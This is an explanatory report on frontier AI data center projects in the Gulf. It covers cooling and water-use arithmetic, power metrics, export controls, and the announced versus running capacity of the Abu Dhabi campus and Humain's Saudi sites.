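# Building Frontier AI Data Centers in the Gulf and Other Dry Regions

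## What has to be judged, and the terms needed to judge it

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers that run day and night. A frontier AI data center has enough specialized processors to train or run the most capable AI models of its time. Since 2025, American AI companies, chipmakers and Gulf governments have agreed to build some of the largest of these sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and developers have also chosen other dry regions. The projects raise questions of engineering, water supply, trade law, military defense and regulation, and people who know one of these subjects well often know little about the others.

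### Inside the building

AI data centers run on AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs. Builders stack the chips in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall, because chips that share a job constantly exchange data, and short cables make the exchange faster. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, reports that one of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. A fast internal network connects the racks so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine.

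Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, and air alone cannot remove it from such a dense rack. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that carry the heat outdoors. In the first, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a second loop of water. That water usually goes through a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, and the third loop releases the heat to the outside air.

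In a dry region, the equipment on the last cooling loop, which releases the heat outdoors, matters most. A cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air, and some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes and evaporates nothing, though it has generally used more electricity. Developers often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, which is usually an accurate description of the liquid that touches the chips, but the site may still have a cooling tower outside. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt site takes roughly half a million to 1.5 million liters once, while a cooling tower loses water to evaporation every day.

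Chips that tolerate warmer coolant weaken the tradeoff between water and electricity. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can provide all the cooling for 45°C coolant until the outside air reaches about 40°C. On Gulf summer afternoons the air gets hotter than that, and a chiller has to help.

### Training, inference and weights

Training creates a model. Chips process a large body of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, to make its next predictions slightly better. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training a frontier model requires a great many chips to communicate constantly for weeks or months, which favors one very large site. Epoch AI estimates that the computing required grows about fivefold a year. Inference needs far fewer chips at a time, often no more than one rack for each copy of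 the model, and operators can place the copies around the world.

Training and inference run on much the same hardware. An announcement that a Gulf campus will handle only inference therefore describes a plan, and the hardware would do little to prevent training there.

A model's weights are the product of its training. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model at full ability and retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft and cannot take the copy back. Inference requires the weights to be on the machines that run it, so even a foreign data center that only answers users' questions holds a copy of them.

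### Megawatts, PUE and WUE

Developers describe these sites in megawatts because power is what they struggle to get, and because the power connection stays in place when the chips are replaced. Cost also rises closely with power. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computers, including $26 billion for servers and networks.

IT load is the power the computers draw, without cooling, lighting or losses in the power supplies. Epoch AI adds 14 percent to the draw of the AI servers to cover other computing equipment, so a site with an IT load of 100 megawatts has about 88 megawatts for the racks. At 100 kilowatts a rack, that is enough for about 877 racks and 63,000 chips. The true number would be a little lower, since the racks draw somewhat more than 100 kilowatts.

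A headline figure may mean IT load or the capacity of the whole site, and press releases often leave this unclear. Across the 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts of IT load and 20.4 gigawatts in total, or 30 percent more. Sites tend to draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Where a developer publishes neither number, outsiders can estimate the load from satellite images by counting the cooling units and their fans. Epoch AI believes that four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is accurate enough to catch a gross exaggeration but not to settle a dispute over 20 percent.

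Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. If the 100-megawatt site runs at full load for a year of 8,760 hours, its computers use 876 million kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI, citing the Uptime Institute, an industry body, gives an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. At that PUE, the whole site uses 1,261 million kilowatt-hours. At Google's 2025 average of 1.09, it uses 955 million. The difference equals the output of 35 megawatts of generation running all year.

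Annual PUE is an average, but power lines must carry the site's load in the hottest hour. Engineers therefore also use peak PUE, the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Peak PUE is higher because cooling uses the most power in summer, so annual PUE alone doesn't show how much power capacity a desert site needs.

Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. An international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-9, defines it. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

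water in cubic meters = WUE × IT electricity in kilowatt-hours ÷ 1,000

At a WUE of 1.0, chosen for easy arithmetic, the 100-megawatt site uses 876,000 cubic meters of water a year, or 2.4 million liters a day. At 0.1 it uses a tenth of that. Multiplying WUE by the site's total electricity instead of its IT electricity is an easy mistake, and at a PUE of 1.44 it inflates the answer by 44 percent.

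WUE figures from different sources may not be comparable. Masanet notes that some analysts count all the water a site takes in and others count only consumption, the part that does not come back. Cooling towers regularly discharge water to flush out minerals, so the two counts differ. WUE also stops at the site boundary and leaves out the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity. (United Nations tables use the same three letters for "water use efficiency", in dollars per cubic meter, which is a different thing.)

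The PUE and WUE quoted for a site have to come from the same design. A site with cooling towers can have an excellent PUE and a poor WUE, and one with chillers and dry coolers can have the reverse, so neither ratio is enough to judge a design by itself.

### Why the Gulf, and why it is hard

American developers already go where power is plentiful and permits come quickly, and Epoch AI points to Texas and its natural gas as an example. The Gulf also has gas, along with sunshine, empty land, state funds with money to invest, and governments that can approve a site quickly. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the Abu Dhabi campus would have ten square miles of land and a mix of nuclear, solar and gas power. Abigael (2026), in *UAE could move ahead in AI race*, reported a claim made at a Dubai conference in December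 that electricity shortages in other countries could put the UAE ahead.

The Commerce Department's announcement also emphasized the location, within 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's people. For chatbots this is a weak argument, because a signal crosses that distance through fiber in about 16 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, according to Epoch AI's figures. A user in Mumbai would hardly notice if the chips were in Texas. Self-driving cars and video games are more sensitive to delay, but the case for building in the Gulf rests mainly on power, land and money.

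The difficulties are heat, an almost complete lack of fresh water, US export controls on the chips, and war. The UAE has been revising its plans for the campus since the Iran war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report that cites six people familiar with the matter. The energy advantage also has a limit, as the full campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

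The same names recur in nearly every agreement:

- G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, the UAE's "national AI champion" in the Commerce Department's words, and the builder of the campus.
- Khazna Data Centers, which Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes as a G42 company specializing in AI infrastructure, puts up the buildings.
- Core42 is G42's cloud company and rents out computing.
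- MGX is an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company for AI. It was an early investor in Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese group SoftBank.
- Humain is Saudi Arabia's state AI company, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025.
- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main intended user of Stargate UAE, the first large cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus.
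- Oracle, an American software and cloud company, runs data centers for OpenAI.
- Microsoft sells cloud computing and owns a stake in G42.
- Amazon, the largest cloud provider, has agreed to build AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia with Humain.
- Nvidia designs most of the chips that these companies want to install.
- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, runs export controls and decides who may receive those chips.

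### What "water-scarce" means

People use "water-scarce" loosely, but a published measure makes the claim testable. Arguments about data centers most often cite baseline water stress, from the World Resources Institute, which divides the demand for water by the renewable supply, the water that rain and rivers replace each year. A country that uses at least 40 percent of its supply has high stress, and at 80 percent the stress is extremely high. Twenty-five countries pass the upper mark, and the full list in Down To Earth's *West Asia and North Africa most water-stressed* includes all six Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE). It also includes Belgium, because the ratio measures competition for water, so a rainy country with many users can score badly.

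The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes a similar ratio, which compares freshwater withdrawals with renewable resources. The 2022 values below come from *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025).

| Country | Withdrawals as a share of renewable fresh water | Renewable fresh water per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 3,851% | 4 m³ |
| UAE | 1,510% | 15 m³ |
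| Saudi Arabia | 974% | 75 m³ |
| Qatar | 431% | 20 m³ |
| Oman | 117% | 296 m³ |
| World | 18% | 5,326 m³ |

Bahrain falls between Qatar and Oman on water stress. A share above 100 percent means that a country takes out more water than nature replaces, mostly by pumping old groundwater. The two measures rank the countries differently, with WRI naming Oman among the most stressed and leaving the UAE out of that group. By both measures, every Gulf state is clearly water-stressed.

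Neither number is enough to judge whether a particular site is acceptable. WRI's *Aqueduct Water Risk Indicators* warns that local conditions vary and that the stress measure ignores water quality, and its data cover 1979 to 2019. Desalinated seawater also doesn't count as renewable supply. In the Gulf, the extra liter for a data center will often come from a desalination plant or from treated sewage, and supplying it uses electricity and produces brine. In a dry inland region, the same liter may come from a well that a town also depends on. WRI cites Singapore and Las Vegas as places that do well with very little water, through desalination, reuse and the removal of thirsty lawns.

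### The questions, in order

The questions below are ordered by how their answers depend on one another. What the parties mean to build comes first because the water and power needs depend on it. Water comes before power because the choice of cooling changes how much electricity the site uses. Licensing comes next because a license matters only if the site can physically run, followed by security and leverage, which matter only once the chips are allowed there.

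1. What have the parties agreed to build, and how much of it exists?
2. How much water will the site consume, and where will that water come from?
3. How well have developers' water claims held up in other dry regions?
4. Can the power system carry the load on the hottest day of the year?
5. Will the US government let the chips go, and on what conditions?
6. Who checks that the recipients keep those conditions?
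7. Could the site withstand a military attack, or recover from one?
8. Can the developer keep its weights out of the hands of spies and of the host government?
9. Once the site is running, who depends on whom, and who could cut the other off?
10. Can regulators still oversee a model that runs in another country?
11. Would the same money buy a better result somewhere else?

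## Finding out what has been agreed and what has been built

Companies use the word "capacity" both for computers already serving customers and for undeveloped desert land covered by a signed memorandum. The planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi projects totals more than 11 gigawatts. As of early December 2026, the clearest published figure for an AI cluster running under either plan was 1.1 megawatts.

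### The stages of a project

An announcement binds its signatories to almost nothing, and phrases such as "up to", "targeting" and "framework agreement" are the usual signs of this. When Humain publicized its deals with Nvidia, the AI developer xAI and Amazon in November 2025, it added a notice that actual results might differ materially and that it had no duty to update its statements. *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026), published in MEED, a trade magazine that follows Gulf construction, reports that Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for the first part of the campus, so for now the project should count as zero megawatts.

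A contract commits someone to build, lend, buy or rent, and its key details are the price, the customer and the delivery date. Many deals that sound like contracts are less firm. A developer that puts a building out to tender is still looking for a builder. In an "early contractor involvement" deal, the contractor joins before the design is finished and usually before the two sides have agreed on the full price.

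Chips are approved and delivered separately from buildings. They need US permission, which sets only a maximum. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, but it does not show how many they bought or installed. Buyers seldom publish delivery figures. In June 2026, when the first Abu Dhabi buildings were well advanced, Mujtaba could only guess in *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* that the site would use Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

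A finished building has power and cooling in place but may have no working computers. During commissioning, the next stage, engineers test the power supply, cooling and networks before normal operation. The cluster is running only after that stage, and good evidence that it is running includes its size in megawatts and a named customer who uses it. Anyone judging a project should record the stage, date and source of each claim, since most of the confusion about the Gulf comes from quoting a figure from one stage as if it belonged to another.

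### Abu Dhabi

The presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's computing would be reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus, so adding the two figures counts the same gigawatt twice. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

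Builders began clearing land in June 2025. By December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, and Telecompaper reported that commissioning was beginning. So 200 megawatts had been built, but none had been shown to be running. The evidence comes mainly from Khazna, which has an interest in reporting progress. Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, 2026, still listed the running power as zero, but its latest high-resolution satellite image was a year old. The page also lists both buildings as operational on December 1, 2026, but that is a forecast based on the 2025 image.

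The meaning of "phase" has also changed. In May 2025 the Commerce Department used "Phase 1" for the 1-gigawatt data center. By December 2026 "first phase" meant the 200 megawatts, which a photo caption published with *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) called complete. A reader who combined the two would wrongly conclude that a gigawatt was ready.

The delay on these two buildings has been modest so far. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE On Track for 2026 Launch* (2025) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the date for the 200 megawatts. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the end of the year. The rest of the gigawatt looks less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for finishing it is January 2028, and its optimistic case had eight more 100-megawatt buildings starting in December 2025. Khazna's December 2026 statement described the next phase only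 as "mobilizing", which normally means moving workers and equipment onto the site. If the remaining buildings start now and take 18 months, as the first two did, they would be finished in mid-2028 at the earliest. The government's revision of the campus plan since the Iranian attacks could change the schedule again.

Microsoft's new capacity in the UAE lies outside the campus. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* names the company as the main tenant of a 100-megawatt building that Khazna is putting up in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai. This is a market-research listing, which is weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft or Khazna, and it doesn't cover the cloud data centers Microsoft already runs in the country. The Ajman building also shows that Khazna's dates can slip. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* gave the opening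 as the third quarter of 2025, but Khazna was only about to deliver it in December 2026, more than a year late. MEED also reported two smaller Khazna buildings in Abu Dhabi, with a combined 60 megawatts, due in August and December 2026.

### Saudi Arabia

Nearly all the Saudi plans run through Humain, and its capacity targets have changed quickly. In September 2026, Middle East AI News gave them as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put the 2030 target at 3 gigawatts.

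The money committed so far is far less than the targets would cost. The same Arab News report describes a deal that gave the oil company Aramco 49 percent of Humain and left 51 percent with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and included SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment. The National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, added loans of up to $667 million in November. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, so these sums cover roughly 3 percent. Partners and other lenders may supply much of the rest, but they would have to supply nearly all of it to reach 3 gigawatts.

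Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) notes that the larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines sized for 1 gigawatt of computers, while the smaller, up to $293 million, pays for chips for about 25 megawatts. The commentary describes this as a bet that power connections will become the scarce resource. A simpler explanation is that grid equipment costs far less than chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks for a gigawatt at $26 billion, about 70 times the grid loan, so a developer can afford to build connections for computers it may never buy. At that rate, those for 25 megawatts would cost about $650 million, more than twice the chip loan.

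Little computing capacity is running so far. Humain opened an Nvidia-based cloud around the start of September 2026, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among its first customers. Ismail (2026) gives its size as 1.1 megawatts, or about 470 chips at the ratios worked out below. Humain said the cluster was more than 90 percent busy, and Middle East AI News took this as support for the company's claim that demand exceeds supply. But this is weak evidence that customers would fill several hundred thousand chips, because the cluster is so small and the state is one of its customers.

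Humain also uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that systems built with AMD and the network company Cisco were serving customers by early September. Their size is unconfirmed. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, through a joint venture that aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that the original AMD deal was worth $10 billion for 500 megawatts over five years, and that a 200-megawatt partnership with the chipmaker Qualcomm was to begin in 2026.

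Humain's next step with Nvidia is a plan for up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) divides it into 14 megawatts of Blackwell B300 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, and 70 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 70 megawatts and Humain's own cloud the other 20. The Vera Rubin part still depends on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts are in addition to its earlier targets. Some of the capacity was probably already counted in those targets, because Humain had said its cloud would reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, which is almost exactly the sum of the 1.1 megawatts already running and the new 14 and 20.

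The larger sites are at earlier stages:

- At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus, whereas Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned total of 360 megawatts, opening in stages from late 2027. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts.
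- In Riyadh, a 100-megawatt building worth about $1 billion was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). A year earlier, RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* had reported work under way on sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each of up to 100 megawatts, for launch in the second quarter of 2026.
- For a 6-gigawatt campus, Humain has chosen an infrastructure contractor, but MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the arrangement as early contractor involvement.

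The xAI and Amazon projects date from the November 2025 investment forum. Tech Africa News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reported that Humain and xAI would build a site of more than 500 megawatts, and that Amazon would install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. The xAI agreement started with about 18,000 GB300s, the same chips NVIDIA had announced for Humain six months earlier. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) still listed xAI as a partner in September 2026, but the site counts only as announced until there is evidence of construction. Amazon is further along in the country. Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reported that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch in 2026, though its opening would not by itself show that the 150,000 chips had arrived.

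Elsewhere in the Gulf the plans are much smaller. Prabhu (2026), in *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen*, describes one in Oman.

| Project | Owner or builder | Customer | Announced size | Size running | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | G42 | US hyperscalers, approved clouds | 5 GW | None shown | Dec 2026 |
| Stargate UAE (inside the campus) | G42, probably | OpenAI | 1 GW | None shown; 200 MW in commissioning | Dec 2026 |
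| Ajman | Khazna | Microsoft, reportedly | 100 MW | None shown; about to be delivered | Dec 2026 |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | Humain | Saudi ministries and firms | About 35 MW by mid-2027 | 1.1 MW | Sept 2026 |
| AMD and Cisco venture | Humain, AMD, Cisco | Cloud customers | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Live, size unconfirmed | Sept 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | Humain | Unnamed US customer, Humain's cloud | Up to 84 MW | None at announcement | Oct 2026 |
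| Oxagon | Humain, DataVolt | Nebius, preliminary | 360 MW or 1.5 GW | None; 100 MW under construction | Oct 2026 |
| Riyadh (Al-Saad) | Humain | None confirmed | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | None; at tender | Oct 2026 |
| xAI site | Humain, xAI | xAI | Over 500 MW | None shown | Nov 2025 |
| Amazon in Riyadh | Amazon, Humain | Amazon's customers | Up to 150,000 chips | None shown | Nov 2025 |

The announced sizes cannot be added up, because several rows describe the same machines. The owner column is also simplified, since different companies can own the building, own the chips, run the chips and use them. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the UAE and Saudi deals differ widely in how much control the American side keeps.

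### Turning megawatts into chips

Some announcements give megawatts and others give chips, so comparing them requires a conversion:

chips = megawatts × 1,000 ÷ kilowatts per chip

The kilowatts per chip should include the chip's share of processors, networking and other equipment. Humain plans to use 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or about 3.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 64,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts would power about 1.6 million.

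The average covers chip generations with very different power needs. Humain's 14 megawatts of B300s would power about 6,000 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each, while its 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin would power about 21,000, or 3.3 kilowatts each. An American deployment of 7,000 GB300s with 16 megawatts of initial IT load also comes to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, based on figures in a company announcement that ContentEngine LLC republished.

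| Basis | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 200 MW | Chips in 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 chips at 100 kW, plus 14% | 1.6 | 126,000 | 3.2 million |
| B300 (Humain) | 2.3 | 86,000 | 2.1 million |
| Humain's 84 MW average | 3.1 | 64,000 | 1.6 million |
| Vera Rubin (Humain) | 3.3 | 60,000 | 1.5 million |

The simple rack calculation in the top row overestimates the number of chips. The American deployment implies that a GB300 rack draws about 145 kilowatts, unless the site has spare power.

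Overhead can change the answer as much as the choice of chip. If Humain's 84 megawatts include cooling, the chips need less than 3.1 kilowatts each. If the 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi are the capacity of the whole site, only about 3.8 gigawatts would reach the computers at Epoch AI's average ratio of total to IT power. That would be enough for 1.2 million chips at Humain's average power per chip. The Commerce Department's phrase, "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", could refer to the whole site or to the computers alone.

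A data center with fewer chips per megawatt can still provide more computing if each chip is faster. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's value in this unit as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, according to its specification sheet, divided by the figure for Nvidia's older H100. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to provide 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the full gigawatt to provide 2.02 million in 2028. That is about 1,270 per megawatt at first and 2,020 about 13 months later, because the later buildings would hold newer chips.

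The conversion also shows that the numbers in some announcements do not fit together. The 18,000 GB300s for the xAI site need about 41 megawatts, less than a tenth of its advertised size. Nvidia's original Saudi plan was for "several hundred thousand" chips in up to 500 megawatts, but at 2.3 kilowatts per chip, that would power only about 215,000. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that the plan later grew to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, some in the United States. That many chips would need between 1.4 and 2 gigawatts. The 2026 expansion includes 27,000 chips, less than 5 percent of the 600,000.

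### The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that the date of the comparison matters a great deal. Epoch AI's count for January 2026 was over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of those arrived that year, and it found in its October 2026 update that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chipmakers would sell about 25 million in 2026, and the stock would reach roughly 40 million by the end of December. The United States has received 72 percent of the computing sold or made since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the same share of 40 million would be about 29 million.

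Against those totals, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, once running, would be about 0.6 percent of the world's AI computing and 0.9 percent of America's. Humain's 1.1 megawatts would be around 1,400 H100-equivalents, a few thousandths of one percent. These shares leave out the AMD systems and any chips that cloud companies already had in the region. Epoch AI's import data put a loose upper limit of 18 percent on the whole Gulf's share, because that is the combined share of every country other than the United States and China.

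Comparing megawatts instead of chips gives a similar answer if both sides include the same equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips alone draw over 10 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts whole data centers and estimates about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The 200 megawatts are 0.7 percent of that total, but would appear to be 2 percent if compared with the chips alone. *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, of which the 5-gigawatt campus would provide 1.4 percent if all of it were running by then.

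The site matters more to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the company had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and tripled it in 2025, so the first 200 megawatts would equal about a ninth of its capacity at the end of 2025.

Some published rankings put the Gulf far higher. Voronoi (2025) places the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That total is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire world in January 2026, and it would make each chip equal to more than 120 H100s, far more than any existing chip. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives much the same ranking and cites Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters as its main source. The ranking apparently counts planned sites at their full future size, so most of the UAE's total would come from buildings that do not exist yet.

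## Estimating the water a Gulf data center will use

A 1-gigawatt data center in the Gulf could evaporate more than 40,000 cubic meters of fresh water a day, or almost none. The amount depends on the equipment that releases its heat outdoors and on how warm a coolant its chips can tolerate. Anyone who knows both can estimate the water use with a short calculation.

### How the heat gets outdoors

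Heat flows on its own only from a hotter material to a cooler one, so each cooling loop has to be a few degrees cooler than the one it takes heat from, unless a chiller moves heat between them. The temperature of the coolant entering the rack, called the inlet temperature, determines which outdoor equipment will work.

A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, and by Masanet's rule of thumb the water stays about 5°C warmer. A cooling tower can cool water further, because evaporation draws heat out of it. Its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. The wet-bulb temperature is far below the ordinary air temperature in dry desert air and close to it in humid air. A chiller can go below both limits by using electricity to move heat from cold water to a hotter surface. That electricity also becomes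 heat, which the outdoor equipment has to release too.

| Outdoor equipment | Evaporates water on site? | Main difficulty in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Open cooling tower | Yes | Humid coastal air |
| Closed-circuit cooling tower (sprays water over sealed pipes) | Yes | Humid coastal air |
| Dry cooler | No | Afternoon heat |
| Dry cooler with water spray on the incoming air | Only when the spray runs | Draws water on the hottest days |
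| Chiller with dry cooler | No | Draws extra power on the hottest days |
| District cooling (chilled water piped from a central plant) | No, but the central plant may | Hides the water from the site's WUE |

The water used in district cooling is easy to overlook because the customer buys chilled water and doesn't run the cooling towers. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), for example, lists purchased chilled water under energy, in megawatt-hours.

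In a closed-circuit tower, even the outdoor loop is closed, but water sprayed over the outside of the pipes still evaporates all day. A claim that explicitly rules out evaporation is therefore better than one that only says the loop is closed. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) comes closer to ruling it out. It contrasts the company's New Mexico site with data centers that use evaporative cooling, and gives a one-time fill of about 2.5 million gallons (9,500 cubic meters). Oracle says it uses closed loops at all its large AI campuses, but Khazna is constructing the Abu Dhabi buildings, so Oracle's statement can't replace Khazna's own design documents.

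### Summer heat, humidity and warm coolant

Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modeled liquid-cooled racks through a typical year of weather in 57 cities to find the lowest inlet temperature at which each site could do without chillers for 99.5 percent of the year, or all but 44 hours. An inlet temperature of 33°C was enough with evaporative cooling, and 49°C with dry coolers, in every city except Abu Dhabi, which needed 34°C and 50°C.

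Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Humain plans to install, can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. That is well above 34°C, so a site in Abu Dhabi could cool them with towers and hardly ever run a chiller. Dry coolers need a limit of 50°C, so a site that used them would still need chillers or a water spray on summer afternoons. The cooling company Frore Systems advertises equipment that keeps Nvidia's Blackwell chips running on 53°C coolant. If that works at scale, dry coolers alone could cool the chips almost all year, even in Abu Dhabi.

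Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power. When Zhang and colleagues included this effect in their model, total electricity use with evaporative cooling was lowest at an inlet temperature of 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, although cooling energy alone kept falling at higher temperatures. PUE doesn't capture this loss, because the extra power counts as IT load and makes the ratio look better. Nvidia may have reduced the problem in newer chips, but it is still unclear how much power a Vera Rubin chip draws at 45°C.

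Liquid cooling also rarely removes all the heat. Masanet describes racks with cold plates on the processors and fans for everything else. The fan-cooled parts need cooler air than a Gulf summer provides, so even a site whose chips tolerate heat very well will probably run some chillers.

The weather also differs within the region. Riyadh's air is hot but dry, so a cooling tower works well there and evaporates a lot of water. On the coast, humidity raises the wet-bulb temperature, so a tower can't cool water as far, which matters most for older equipment that needs cold water. Humidity doesn't affect dry coolers, which perform worst on hot inland afternoons.

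The modeling suggests that ordinary cold plates can cool the servers if the coolant is warm enough, and neither a cooling tower nor a dry cooler needs a cold river or sea. The National (2025) now looks too pessimistic in reporting that the Middle East's lack of cold water would force operators to use two-phase immersion cooling, which submerges servers in a fluid that removes heat by boiling.

### A 1-gigawatt example

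Computers drawing 1 gigawatt all year use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At a WUE of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour:

8.76 billion kWh × 1.8 L ÷ 1,000 = 15.8 million cubic meters a year, or about 43,000 a day

By Masanet's figure for indoor water use, that would supply about 83,000 American homes.

The figure of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour is an illustrative input, but it is physically plausible. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so a tower that shed all its heat by evaporation would use about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat. A chiller that used one unit of electricity to move five units of heat would add a fifth to the heat, raising water use to 1.8 liters. Real sites vary widely. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives 0.09 to 1.80 for the largest American operators, depending on climate and technology, and 1.99 to 4.00 for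 traditional evaporative systems.

Measurements from a hot, dry city are a better basis for an estimate than an assumption. Microsoft's data centers in Phoenix, Arizona, withdrew 981,000 cubic meters of water in the year to June 2025 and used 954,206 megawatt-hours of electricity in total. Microsoft gives an average PUE of 1.16 for the Americas, which implies about 823,000 megawatt-hours for the computers and a WUE of about 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. This WUE counts all the water withdrawn, including any that went down the drain. Microsoft also reported that WUE at Phoenix improved by 23 percent that year, so the figure would have been considerably higher a year earlier.

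The table applies four values of WUE to the same 1-gigawatt load. The desalination column is based on 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, a reasonable figure for a modern plant that forces seawater through membranes.

| Basis | WUE (L/kWh) | Water per year | Water per day | Electricity to desalinate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water design expected in the UAE | 0.2 | 1.8 million m³ | 4,800 m³ | 6 GWh (0.07% of IT load) |
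| Microsoft in Phoenix, calculated | 1.2 | 10.5 million m³ | 29,000 m³ | 37 GWh (0.4%) |
| Illustrative | 1.8 | 15.8 million m³ | 43,000 m³ | 55 GWh (0.6%) |
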